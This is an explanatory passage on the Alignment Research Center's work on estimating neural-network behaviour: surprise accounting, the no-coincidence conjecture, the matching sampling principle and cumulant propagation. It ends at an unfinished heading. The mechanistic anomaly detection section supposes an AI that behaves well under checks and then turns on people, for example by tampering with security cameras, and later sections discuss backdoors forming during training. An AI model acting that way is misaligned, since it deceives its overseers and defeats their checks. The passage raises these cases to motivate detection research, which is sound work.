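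An explanation therefore has at least three costs, and an explanation with a low cost of one kind can have a high cost of another:

| Explanation | Length | Time to use it | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "run every input", for a circuit with 20 input bits | one short instruction | about a million runs | almost none |
| "193,707,721 divides 2⁶⁷ − 1", to show that the second number is not prime | 28 bits for the divisor | one division | about 10.7 million trial divisions |
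| the 1,000-bit seed of a secure random-number generator, for a million bits of its output | 1,000 bits, plus the generator | very little | up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ guesses by trying every seed |

For the network that finds the largest number, using the second strategy takes 34 million operations. A team of researchers had to understand the network before they could find the strategy, and the proof's length does not include their work.

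The third problem may be the most serious for large networks. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it returns on each input. Christiano and colleagues show that, under assumptions of this kind, even a simple fact such as "this circuit always returns 1" can become infeasible to prove. The circuit may have had a short explanation before it was scrambled, and whoever scrambled it may still know that explanation.

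For this reason, the Alignment Research Center wants to build an explanation while a network is training and its structure is still forming, as its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes. In the version Hilton outlined, an explanation would start with many free parameters. The same kind of gradual adjustment that trains the network would then tune them to lower the total surprise.

Matolcsi (2025), who had worked at the centre until January 2025, doubted in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that this would work. Matolcsi pointed out that a network's behaviour includes countless details, most of which are not worth explaining. A method with a limited budget has to choose which details to explain, and Matolcsi knew of no good way to choose. The method would have to work on explaining deception, even if deception did nothing for the network's performance, while ignoring other details equally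 irrelevant to performance.

A researcher at the centre replied in 2026 that its plan had changed and no longer required such a decision. The new plan would use a family of estimators, one for each computing budget m. A single explanation, about as long as the network's list of parameters, would describe the structure that the network had learned. The estimator would handle unstructured details by computing for longer, so they would not lengthen the explanation. A question about a very specific case, which took n bits to specify, might require about n additional bits of advice. The plan would separate the length of an explanation from the time needed to use it, but nobody has yet carried it out for a large trained network.

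### Descriptions with a time limit

Information theory has a similar way of separating structure from detail. A *two-part code* describes data by first naming a class that contains it and then specifying which member it is. Suppose a string of 1,000 bits contains 100 ones in no discernible order. Naming the class "strings of 1,000 bits with 100 ones" takes about 10 bits for the number of ones, and specifying the member takes about 464 more. The total of 474 bits is less than half the length of the string.

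The singleton class, which contains only this string, does equally well by this measure. Naming the class takes all 474 bits, and then there is nothing left to pick out. Minimising the total length cannot break this tie, just as it cannot break the one between the exhaustive check and no explanation. *Sophistication* can, because it is roughly the length of the shortest first part whose class leaves only random-looking detail for the second part. In the example this is about 10 bits, apart from a fixed overhead, while the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints it, is around 474 bits.

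Neither quantity is computable, because both depend on all programs, however long they run. Time-limited versions count only programs that finish within a given number of steps. A million bits from a random-number generator have low time-limited complexity, because a fast program can reproduce them from the seed. But they look like coin tosses to anyone who has only the bits, so limiting the time a description takes to run does not limit the time needed to find it.

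The Alignment Research Center applies these ideas to AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine every weight in the network, so a very short program describes it completely. However, running that program means repeating the entire training. A list of the weights is much longer but takes hardly any time to use. There may be other programs in between, each longer and faster than the last, and the centre currently guesses that an explanation should consist of such a series. The centre cites recent work by Finzi, Qiu and colleagues as a formal treatment of sophistication with limited computation.

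The aim is to find a reference class in which the given network is typical. Its trained weights are very unusual among random weights but might be typical of the results of a certain training process. An estimator that works well on average over those results could then work for this network. The centre says its thinking here is half-baked and that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

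These codes describe only the outputs, whereas an explanation in surprise accounting must show what about a given circuit makes its outputs unsurprising. Hilton's circuit outputs 256 ones in a row. "256 ones" is a very short description of those outputs, but it doesn't mention the circuit, so it cannot explain why these particular gates produce them.

### Whether a short explanation must exist

These scores would be of little use if most surprising facts had no short explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has some reason behind it, though the reason need not be a proof. This is the *no-coincidence principle*. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, few mathematicians would accept that this had happened for no reason.

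A real example is Pafnuty Chebyshev's 1853 observation that, up to most limits, more primes leave the remainder 3 than the remainder 1 when divided by 4. A good heuristic explanation took decades to find. The square of every odd prime leaves the remainder 1, so if the primes and their powers, suitably weighted, balance between the two remainders, the primes themselves must lean towards 3. In 2025 the known proofs still assumed unproved strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

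An improbable fact is not necessarily outrageous. Any particular first k digits of a random binary sequence have probability 2⁻ᵏ, but some digits must come up, and specifying them takes k bits. Christiano and colleagues use this length to set a threshold for surprise. There are at most 2ᵏ sentences of k bits, so if each has a probability well below 2⁻ᵏ, we should not expect any of them to be true by chance. A true sentence whose surprise is much greater than its length therefore needs a reason.

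Christiano and colleagues think that mathematicians have found adequate heuristic reasons for most of the well-studied regularities of this kind. They name the consistency of strong axiom systems as the best candidate for an exception. The mathematicians' success is evidence for the principle, but mathematicians choose which questions to study and may prefer those that seem to have answers.

To make the principle precise enough to prove or refute, Neyman proposed a formal version in 2025 in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. Let C be such a circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. Say that C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* states that some polynomial-time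 program V, which reads a circuit and an argument π, meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property P, there is an argument π of polynomial length that V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no argument of that length that V accepts.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, let n = 20. There are 2⁴⁰ inputs that end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each has a 2⁻²⁰ chance of producing an output that ends in 20 zeros, so about a million should. The probability that none does is about e to the power −2ⁿ, which is a surprise of 1.5 million bits. Neyman's random circuits have n² layers with n gates in each, so writing one down at this size takes at most about 231,000 bits. We should therefore not expect even one of all the circuits of this size to have the property by chance.

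Some circuits do have the property. One that flips every bit turns 20 zeros at the end into 20 ones, which is obvious from its gates. The conjecture says that every circuit with the property has some structure, even if less obvious, that one can point out to V in a short argument.

Two earlier versions failed. The first was about circuits whose one-bit output is always 1. A program could recognise most of these by running a few random inputs, without any explanation. Random circuits with many layers also often return the same bit on every input, so there was no coincidence to explain. The second version, about circuits that never return a string of n zeros, made sampling infeasible but had the same problem with random circuits. Researchers believe that random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles, which would avoid this problem.

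The figure of 99% makes the conjecture much weaker. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. That equality would imply, among other things, that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Neyman's V may accept some circuits by mistake. For instance, a circuit might leave its first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros, so the circuit has the property with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, and may be unable to distinguish them from those that don't.

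Neyman expects the conjecture to be true, even for arguments only slightly longer than the circuit itself. But it would probably be impossible to prove from the standard axioms, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. The conjecture could also be true for an uninteresting reason, if V accepted arguments that say nothing about a circuit's structure. The Alignment Research Center discussed the underlying intuition with other researchers, who disagreed about it. The centre would like to see any refutation, since it might then give up on explaining neural networks in this sense.

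*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Anyone who accepts the assumption and doubts one of the stronger versions should also doubt the original. As of December 2026, the conjecture appears to have no published proof or refutation. Neither would settle how long it takes to find the arguments, because the conjecture is only about whether they exist.

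### Explaining one output of one network

For a single output, running the network scores better than explaining it. The networks of Gross and colleagues can return 64 different numbers, so one output carries about six bits of surprise if all of them seem equally likely. An explanation with more than six bits of surprise of its own therefore adds more surprise than it can remove on one input. The outputs for all 16.8 million inputs carry about 100 million bits, so even a long explanation improves the score if it accounts for most of them.

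An explanation that covers many inputs also gives information about a single input that running the network on it does not. Given 12, 50, 7, 31, the network returns 50 in the usual way, by attending to the largest number and copying it. This account is less reliable for 3, 1, 2, 0, because the part of the network that copies does not always favour the right answer for numbers below about 7. If the network still returns 3, other parts of it may have made the difference. Someone who saw only the two correct outputs could not tell that the network might have produced them in different ways.

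*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the proposal to look for such differences in powerful AI systems. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center discussed it in a 2023 interview with Filan. The worry is that a system might behave well while people are checking and then turn against them. If its developers had an explanation of why it normally does well, they could raise an alarm when a good-looking output came about in some other way. For example, an AI that guards a building might produce reassuring camera pictures because the building is safe or because the AI has tampered with the cameras.

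The Alignment Research Center says nobody has yet stated this idea in precise mathematical terms. The centre has set aside most of its work on the idea until it better understands why networks perform well.

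## Sampling as the standard for a fixed budget, 2025

A score based on length and surprise ranks two explanations of the same fact, but it doesn't measure whether the resulting estimate is accurate enough for the computing time it took. According to *Competing with sampling*, researchers at the Alignment Research Center wanted deductive estimates of mathematical quantities but had no benchmark until 2025 for judging whether a method was good enough.

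They adopted ordinary random sampling as the benchmark. Anyone can estimate a program's average output by running it on random inputs, and a simple formula gives the expected error for a given number of runs. A deductive estimator should do at least as well in the same time. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave another reason for the change. The centre had earlier tried to define a good explanation in terms of bits of surprise, but it was never clear why an explanation had to meet that definition. Defining an explanation as whatever lets an estimator match sampling makes its use clear.

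The centre intends to use its methods to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Suppose a detector classifies an output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, each condition holds on one input in a million, and we can tell from the system's structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three conditions separately and multiplying the results would take only about three million.

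### The matching sampling principle

Let M be a type of network, θ the parameters of a particular one, and M_θ(x) its output on a random input x. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error of Var[M_θ(x)]/N. To express the budget as a tolerance, write N = 1/ε². The *matching sampling principle*, in its first form, is the conjecture that every M has an estimator G, and every θ a suitable explanation π, such that for every ε > 0:

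- G(θ, π, ε) takes time of order 1/ε² runs of M_θ.
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε²·Var[M_θ(x)].
- The length of π is at most of order the length of θ.
- G is deductive, or in the centre's word "mechanistic".

For example, if a network returns 0 and 1 equally often and the budget is 10,000 runs, then ε is 0.01 and the squared error may be at most 0.25/10,000, so the estimate must be within 0.005 of the true average. Because π comes before ε in the statement, the same explanation must work for every budget.

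The centre has two reasons for the limit on length. It wants to learn π while the network learns θ, so updating π should take about as long as updating θ. It also thinks an object with much more structure than its size would be an outrageous coincidence, of the kind Gowers's principle excludes.

The requirement of deduction matters most. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* (2026) points out that the principle would be trivially true without it, since sampling matches its own performance.

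### A circuit with 1,024 settings

The centre's main example is a circuit with 100 input bits that returns 0 or 1. A simple gate-by-gate calculation gives an estimated average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. If the outputs on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs were independent coin tosses, their average would typically differ from 0.5 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a difference of 0.01 needs an explanation.

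One possible reason is that two gates read the same input bit, which the simple calculation ignores. Once π specifies the shared bit, the estimator can correct the average without running the circuit.

Alternatively, only the first ten input bits may affect the output. These bits have 1,024 settings, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 502 of them. The average of 1,024 coin tosses typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.016, so 0.49 is now unremarkable. This explanation identifies which bits matter, but not the average. There is no further reason why the average is 0.49, so the estimator has to find it by running the circuit.

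Suppose the budget is 512 runs. The estimator checks 512 different settings and presumes an average of 1/2 for the others. If the outputs look like independent fair tosses, each unchecked one has variance 1/4, so the expected squared error is

512 × (1/4) / 1024² ≈ 0.00012.

Sampling 512 random inputs gives (1/4)/512, or about 0.00049. More generally, after m runs the errors are (1024 − m)/(4 × 1024²) and 1/(4m):

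| Runs | Squared error of the deductive estimate | Squared error of sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00024 | no estimate |
| 10 | 0.00024 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.00022 | 0.0025 |
| 512 | 0.00012 | 0.00049 |
| 900 | 0.00003 | 0.00028 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0.00024 |

The deductive estimate has its smallest advantage at 512 runs, where its squared error is a quarter of sampling's. Half of that advantage comes from avoiding repeats, since 512 random inputs reach only about 403 of the 1,024 settings. A sampler who knew which bits mattered could also avoid repeats, for a squared error of 0.00024. The rest comes from presuming 1/2 for the unchecked settings instead of extrapolating from the checked ones, which helps only if the presumption is sound.

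The example separates the structure of a computation, which an explanation can point out, from the part that one can only run. It also shows how an explanation creates useful reference classes. All 2⁹⁰ inputs that share their first ten bits form a class, and π guarantees that one run gives the frequency in the whole class. Without π, the same run gives a deductive estimator information about only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, so its estimate hardly changes, as with the 100 observed outputs in Wu's example.

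Up to 1,024 runs, an estimator can match sampling without the explanation π, because answering 1/2 is accurate enough. Beyond that, sampling keeps improving, while an estimator without π stays at about 1/2. For this circuit, whose average is 0.49, sampling becomes more accurate than that estimator at about 2,600 runs. An estimator with π gives the exact answer from run 1,024 onward.

The centre aims only to match sampling because some computations have a large remainder, and for these there is often a range of budgets at which even the best deductive estimate is only slightly better. It expects that a method able to match sampling for every θ would do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but this is a further hope that the principle doesn't imply. For the catastrophe with probability 10⁻¹⁸, an estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, while sampling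 with N runs has one of about 10⁻¹⁸/N. Always answering 0 therefore meets the accuracy condition for any budget below about 10¹⁸ runs, so a useful estimate of a rare event has to do much better than match sampling. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* describes the same problem with a lock that almost never opens.

### When the explanation contains the answer

The first form of the principle has a loophole, because π can be the average itself. For the circuit, π could be the number 0.4902, which an estimator could output in almost no time. This number is short and accurate, but it does not describe any of the circuit's structure.

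The Alignment Research Center closed this loophole by splitting the input into a context c and a remaining part x. Somebody fixes θ and π, then draws c at random, and the estimator has to find the average over x for that context. The accuracy condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where E_c averages over contexts and E_x over the rest of the input. This is the version that the centre is willing to defend.

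The repair works, for example, on a circuit with a million gates whose output depends on 60 input bits and otherwise looks random. If 50 of these bits belong to c and 10 to x, there are 2⁵⁰ contexts, about 10¹⁵, each with its own average. A table of these averages is about a billion times too long for an explanation comparable in size to the circuit. But π can still specify which bits matter, and the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 settings of the 10 bits in x for whichever context comes up.

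The condition averages over contexts because requiring accuracy in every context would be too strict. A context could itself be a program, and π is written before that program is chosen, so π could not help with the program's structure.

The random context prevents stored answers from making the whole principle trivial, although they may still work for a particular network. If only ten bits of the context matter, a table of 1,024 averages may fit easily into π, and if the context makes no difference, a single number is enough. But the principle covers all types of network, so anyone who hoped to satisfy it with stored answers would also have to deal with the circuit that has 10¹⁵ averages.

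A cleverer cheat would be to sample many contexts in advance, fit a small predictor to their averages, and use that predictor as π. This resembles the multicalibrated predictors described above, and it could pass at a loose tolerance. But the predictor's errors stay fixed while the permitted error shrinks with ε, so at some budget the estimator needs another source of accuracy. If it used sampling for this, only the requirement of deduction would exclude it.

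### Explanations built during training

The principle concerns whether an explanation exists, but an explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. Hilton's example is a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes a network behave differently on certain inputs. Detecting a backdoor from the finished network may be infeasible, so an estimator may need advice that points it out.

The centre therefore proposed a second version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters T(s). The seed includes the network's random starting weights and the random choice of examples at each step. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed and produces the explanation E(s), in time at most of order that of T. The estimator must then match sampling on average over both contexts and seeds:

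E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]].

Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of training and record structure as it forms. For example, if a backdoor with a secret key forms during training, E can record the key at that point instead of searching for it afterwards. If E takes as long as T, producing and explaining the network takes twice as long as producing it alone, which the centre considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

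The original version is the special case in which T and E both have unlimited computation, so T can choose the worst possible θ and E the most helpful π. The centre conjectures, but has not proved, that a suitable E exists for every intermediate case too, so that if T has a certain amount of time or memory, an explainer with the same amount is enough. Most of the practical value depends on this conjecture, since a real developer has neither unlimited computation nor somebody to supply the best π.

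### Arbitrary programs

One can state the principle without ε. Let M′ be a program that runs M on m random inputs and returns the average. It has the same expected output as M, its variance is smaller by a factor of m, and it takes m times as long. An estimator that does as well as one run of M′, in about the same time, therefore does as well as m samples of M. For example, competing with 512 runs of the circuit is the same problem as competing with one run of M′ when m = 512. So it is nearly enough to ask for an estimator that can always compete with a single run, but the same estimator also has to work for every m.

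Another variant replaces the network with a universal machine, which reads θ as a program and runs it for at most a million steps. A single estimator would then have to work for every program, given an explanation of that program. A solution would also apply to networks and other architectures, because any M_θ can be rewritten as a program only a fixed amount longer than θ.

In a third variant the program itself is the random context, so there is no θ, and the estimator gets no explanation. Most random programs have no interesting structure, but the task is harder than that suggests. The estimator's average error must shrink towards 0 as its budget grows, so eventually it has to be right about every program, including the rare structured ones.

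A calculation shows when a rare program begins to matter. Suppose the context is a random 30-bit string, and the estimator answers 1/2 for one particular program that always returns 1. The squared error of 1/4 occurs with probability 2⁻³⁰. Sampling's average squared error is at most 1/4 divided by the number of runs, so by about a billion runs the error from this one program is too large. But by then the estimator has roughly as many runs as there are explanations of 30 bits. The centre expects such an estimator to search systematically for structure, which means it would have to find the explanations itself.

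### A compressed program as the explanation

The centre's proposal for what an explanation might look like is a compressed version of the program. It calls a program θ *efficiently compressible* if a significantly shorter program can construct θ, in time proportional to the length of θ, and then run it. The plan has two steps:

1. Find an estimator that needs no explanation and works for every program that is not efficiently compressible.
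2. For any other program, let π be an efficient compression that cannot itself be compressed much further. Check that π does construct θ, then apply the estimator to π.

The idea is that any structure that misleads an estimator also makes a shorter description possible. In the earlier example, the two halves of a circuit match gate by gate, so the last gate, which tests whether they agree, always returns 1. A full list of the circuit's gates includes the same 100 gates twice. A compressed version lists them once with an instruction to copy them, which makes it explicit that the halves are identical. The estimator still has to infer that comparing something with its own copy always succeeds.

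Fewer than one program in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there aren't enough shorter strings. The centre hopes that a method that works for nearly all random programs will also work for all the incompressible ones. This doesn't follow from the counting argument, because the compression has to be efficient. If a method fails on one program in a thousand, one can describe each failure by its place in a list of failures, which saves about ten bits. But recovering the program from its place means working through the list, which takes far longer than writing the program down. Some failures may therefore have no efficient compression.

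By 2026 the Alignment Research Center had also found a problem with the proposal as stated. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a hypothetical network that first applies a one-way function to its own weights. The result might be a highly structured program even though the weights look random. Compressing the weights would then require inverting the one-way function, which is infeasible, while computing the result and compressing that could be easy. The explanation should therefore sometimes describe something the network computes from its weights, but the proposal gives no general rule for choosing what to describe.

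The same post describes the explanation as a structured probability distribution that the actual weights could plausibly have been drawn from, much like the reference class the centre seeks for AlphaZero. It is unclear whether an explainer could build this distribution as fast as training builds the network.

### What counts as deduction

The most basic objection to the principle is that nobody has defined "deductive". Hilton accepts that a definition would make the work much easier, but says the centre's researchers can classify most cases with confidence. They ask whether a method ever assumed that one case resembles another without identifying why it should.

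The rule applies to a network's parts as well as its outputs. If two neurons vary together on 100 inputs, a deductive estimator may not assume that they do so on the other inputs. It also may not avoid the rule by constructing a complicated object from the weights and sampling that instead. It may still choose at random which inputs to examine.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the difference with a function λ(i), which is +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise. The task is to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰. A sampler computes λ for m random numbers and divides the sum by m. A deductive estimator can use the same numbers, but it takes the average of the unseen values to be 0, so it divides the sum by 2³⁰.

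If the values behave like independent coin tosses, the deductive estimate has a typical error of about 0.00003, compared with about 0.03 for a sample of 1,000 numbers. This presumption is reasonable here because the Riemann hypothesis implies that sums of λ grow only slightly faster than sums of coin tosses. For another function, the same presumption could be badly wrong. The centre's answer is that some argument would then explain why, and that π should contain that argument.

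The test is usable in clear cases, but outsiders cannot check a proof of the principle while one of its conditions depends on the judgement of the people who proposed it. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* also questions whether π should be called an explanation, since a formal object as large as the network may improve estimates without helping any human understand the network. Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word, but defends the idea as useful for estimation.

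### Explanations that nobody can check

A second dispute is about whether the estimator should have to verify π. The Alignment Research Center required verification in its earlier no-coincidence conjecture. The matching sampling principle does not, so π may contain claims that the estimator has to accept without verification.

The centre defends this with an example of an unlucky choice of parameters. Suppose θ has 20 bits, and each of its roughly one million possible values gives an unrelated, random-looking table of 1,024 outputs. A training algorithm tries every value and keeps the one with the highest average output, which will be about 0.58. An estimator that doesn't account for this selection will use 1/2 as its estimate for each output it hasn't checked. After 100 runs, its squared error is about 0.005, twice that of sampling.

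The explainer watched the search, so it knows that θ is an extreme case. But it has no short proof of this, because the table has no structure that would make its average high. It can only assert that θ was the highest of a million, and the estimator has to accept this without proof. With that information, the estimator can presume 0.58 for the unchecked settings and do better than sampling again.

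The same table of outputs can need different explanations depending on how somebody found it. In the main example, the average of 0.49 arose by accident and was not included in π. Here the average of 0.58 is just as patternless, but selection produced it, so π should include the selection. Including it also brings π closer to stating the answer, and the random context is again needed to prevent abuse.

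Another option is to require verification but give the estimator more time. In the example, θ has 20 bits, so multiplying the 100 runs by 20 gives 2,000, enough to check every setting. In general, choosing the most extreme of 2ᵏ candidates raises the squared deviation by a factor of order k, and increasing the time by a factor of the same order compensates. The centre rejects this option largely because multiplying the computation by the length of θ would be impractical for a large network.

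It also argues that "train and explain" already guarantees accuracy on average over seeds, whether or not the estimator can check π. This guarantee is weaker than verification. If the average squared error is within the limit, at most one training run in 100 can have a squared error more than 100 times the limit, but the developer cannot tell whether theirs is such a run.

### Whether the principle is true

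The principle is a bold conjecture. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two networks that play chess. If the principle is true, someone with the right information about the networks' training could reason about the rules and the strengths of their strategies to estimate how often one beats the other, without running any games. This estimate would be as good as one from actual games that took the same computing time.

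The argument for the principle is that checking cases blindly should never work better than choosing them with knowledge of the structure. The centre infers that if an estimator still does worse than sampling, the explanation it was given must be incomplete.

Put this way, the principle could become impossible to refute, since its defenders can blame any failure on π. The limit on length helps, because a computation would be a counterexample if all its adequate explanations were much longer than θ. But proving that no short explanation works is difficult, especially while the meaning of "deductive" is unsettled.

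The principle is easier to test when θ is empty and all the parameters are random. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the estimator then needs no explanation π, because there is no learned structure to describe. If no method could match sampling on such problems, a missing π could not be the reason.

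## Tests on random and trained networks, 2025 to 2026

The Alignment Research Center's first problem with random parameters concerned half-spaces. Given k random directions in n-dimensional space, the task was to find how often another random direction x lies within 90 degrees of all of them. Sampling estimates this frequency by drawing many values of x and counting those that do.

A deductive estimate can start from the presumption of independence. Since x lies within 90 degrees of any given direction half the time, the estimated chance that it lies within 90 degrees of both of two directions is 1/4. If the directions are about 53 degrees apart, their dot product is 0.6 and the true chance is 0.352. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center describes an algorithm that replaces each yes-or-no condition with a polynomial in x. It multiplies the polynomials together one at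 a time, keeping only the best low-degree approximation after each step. In this example, polynomials of degree 1 already give 1/4 + 0.6/(2π), or 0.345.

The degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is no more than the number of sampling runs the budget allows, where n is the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a budget of 10,000 runs allows degree 2. The Alignment Research Center reports that this algorithm is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice. By May 2026 the center had extended the approach to other averages of random products, including the share of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula, but it had not solved the case where a learning algorithm chooses the directions.

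The centre also hoped that deductive estimates could always do strictly better than sampling. After N runs, sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/N. The sum of these errors over all budgets is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) describe the conjecture that some deductive estimator always has a finite sum, which requires its error to shrink slightly faster than 1/N. They found such estimators for random logical formulas and two other problems, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, so the conjecture is false in general. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that deductive estimates do as well as sampling.

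### Following a distribution through a network

For neural networks, the centre's method tracks *cumulants*, numbers that describe how random quantities vary together. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X, and the second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y. In general, the mean of a product is a sum over all ways of dividing its factors into groups, where each group contributes its cumulant:

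E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z)

The last term in each line is the part that the smaller groups don't explain. Suppose A and B are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and C = AB. Every pair has covariance 0, yet ABC is always 1, so the third-order cumulant is 1. In a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are 0.

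*Cumulant propagation*, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, calculates each network layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. It extends mean and covariance propagation to higher orders and, like them, requires an approximation only at the ReLU steps.

For example, take independent standard normal inputs x₁ and x₂. The first layer computes z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, then applies a ReLU to each to get h₁ and h₂. The network returns ReLU(h₁ − h₂). Tracking cumulants up to the second order gives:

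1. z₁ and z₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.6.
2. h₁ and h₂ each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Their covariance is roughly 0.6 × ½ × ½ = 0.15, because each ReLU passes on changes in its input half the time.
3. h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382.
4. If h₁ − h₂ were normal, the final ReLU would have a mean of 0.399 × √0.382, or 0.246.

The true mean is 0.178. Ignoring the covariance would have given 0.329, so tracking it removes more than half of the error. Part of the remaining error comes from the approximation in step 2, since the exact covariance is 0.180. The rest arises because h₁ − h₂ is far from normal. It is exactly 0 on the 35% of inputs where z₁ and z₂ are both negative, and only higher-order cumulants reflect this.

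The approximation improves with width because each value in the next layer then adds up many terms instead of two, and such sums are close to normal by the central limit theorem. The third-order cumulant of h₁ is about 0.33. If n independent values like h₁ are added and the sum is divided by √n, the result has a third-order cumulant of about 0.33/√n, which is 0.23 for two values and 0.02 for 256.

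### How the budget sets the level of detail

Wu and colleagues turned this into a method for random networks in May 2026. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who estimated the number of Sudoku grids.) In their networks every layer has n values, the inputs are standard normal, and the weights are independent normal numbers with variance 2/n. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ, which sampling needs about nᴷ runs to reach. For a width of 256, ignoring constant factors:

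| Highest order tracked | Relations covered | Squared error | Runs that sampling needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | single values | 1/256 | 256 |
| 2 | pairs | 1/65,536 | 65,536 |
| 3 | groups of three | 1/16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| 4 | groups of four | 1/4.3 billion | 4.3 billion |

Given a permitted squared error ε², the method uses the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². More computation therefore allows a finer description of the same network, much as more trial divisions placed a number in a narrower class.

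The method's advantage over sampling depends on where the permitted squared error, ε², falls between two rows of the table. One run of the network takes about n² steps per layer, and tracking cumulants up to order K takes about nᴷ⁺¹. If ε² is 1/300, K must be 2, so the method takes about 17 million steps per layer. Sampling needs 300 runs, or about 20 million steps per layer, so there is almost no gain. If ε² is 1/65,536, the method still takes about 17 million steps per layer, but sampling takes 4.3 billion.

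Wu and colleagues first prove that, at every tolerance, the method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. Their second theorem shows that a faster version takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n less than sampling, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². This version stores the cumulants of order three and above in a compressed form that takes up n times less space. For a network of width 256 with four hidden layers, compression cuts the work at K = 3 from about 57 billion operations to about 11 billion.

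Both theorems hold the number of layers fixed while the width grows, so they guarantee nothing at any particular width. They also assume that the function applied after each linear step is a polynomial. ReLU is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues expect the proofs to extend to it.

Earlier versions of cumulant propagation would not have achieved these results. The shortcut in step 2 of the example works for the covariance of two different values, which is only about 1/√n in a wide random network. For the variance of a single value, it would give ¼ instead of 0.341, an error that more width would not remove. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate a value's relations with itself separately. When K is odd, they also track one total from the next order up. When they left out both changes, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

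### Results on random ReLU networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. They found the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs, far more than the computing limit allowed for any of the estimates.

In networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a factor of 1,000. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sampled inputs more evenly, improved on plain sampling by at most a factor of about 10.

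These comparisons count arithmetic operations. On a graphics processor, the method still took less time than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but according to the Alignment Research Center it is often slower. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a small share of the operations, which their code performs inefficiently, and expect better programming to fix it. A gain in running time has not yet been shown for any but the shallowest networks.

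### One network, every input

The estimator uses the weights of one particular network to estimate that network's average output. An average over all random networks would not help, because the weights in the last layer are equally likely to be positive or negative, which makes that average 0 for every output, whatever the given network does. Wu and colleagues point out that they fix the weights and vary the input, while most theory of wide random networks does the reverse.

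The estimate's reference class is one particular network run on all possible inputs. It never uses the singleton class of one network run on one input. The accuracy guarantee, however, is about a wider class of networks. The theorems bound the squared error on average over random weights, so the error for a particular network can be larger. The method neglects higher-order cumulants because they are small in nearly all random networks, which is good evidence that they are small in a given network only if that network is typical of the class.

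### Rare outputs of random networks

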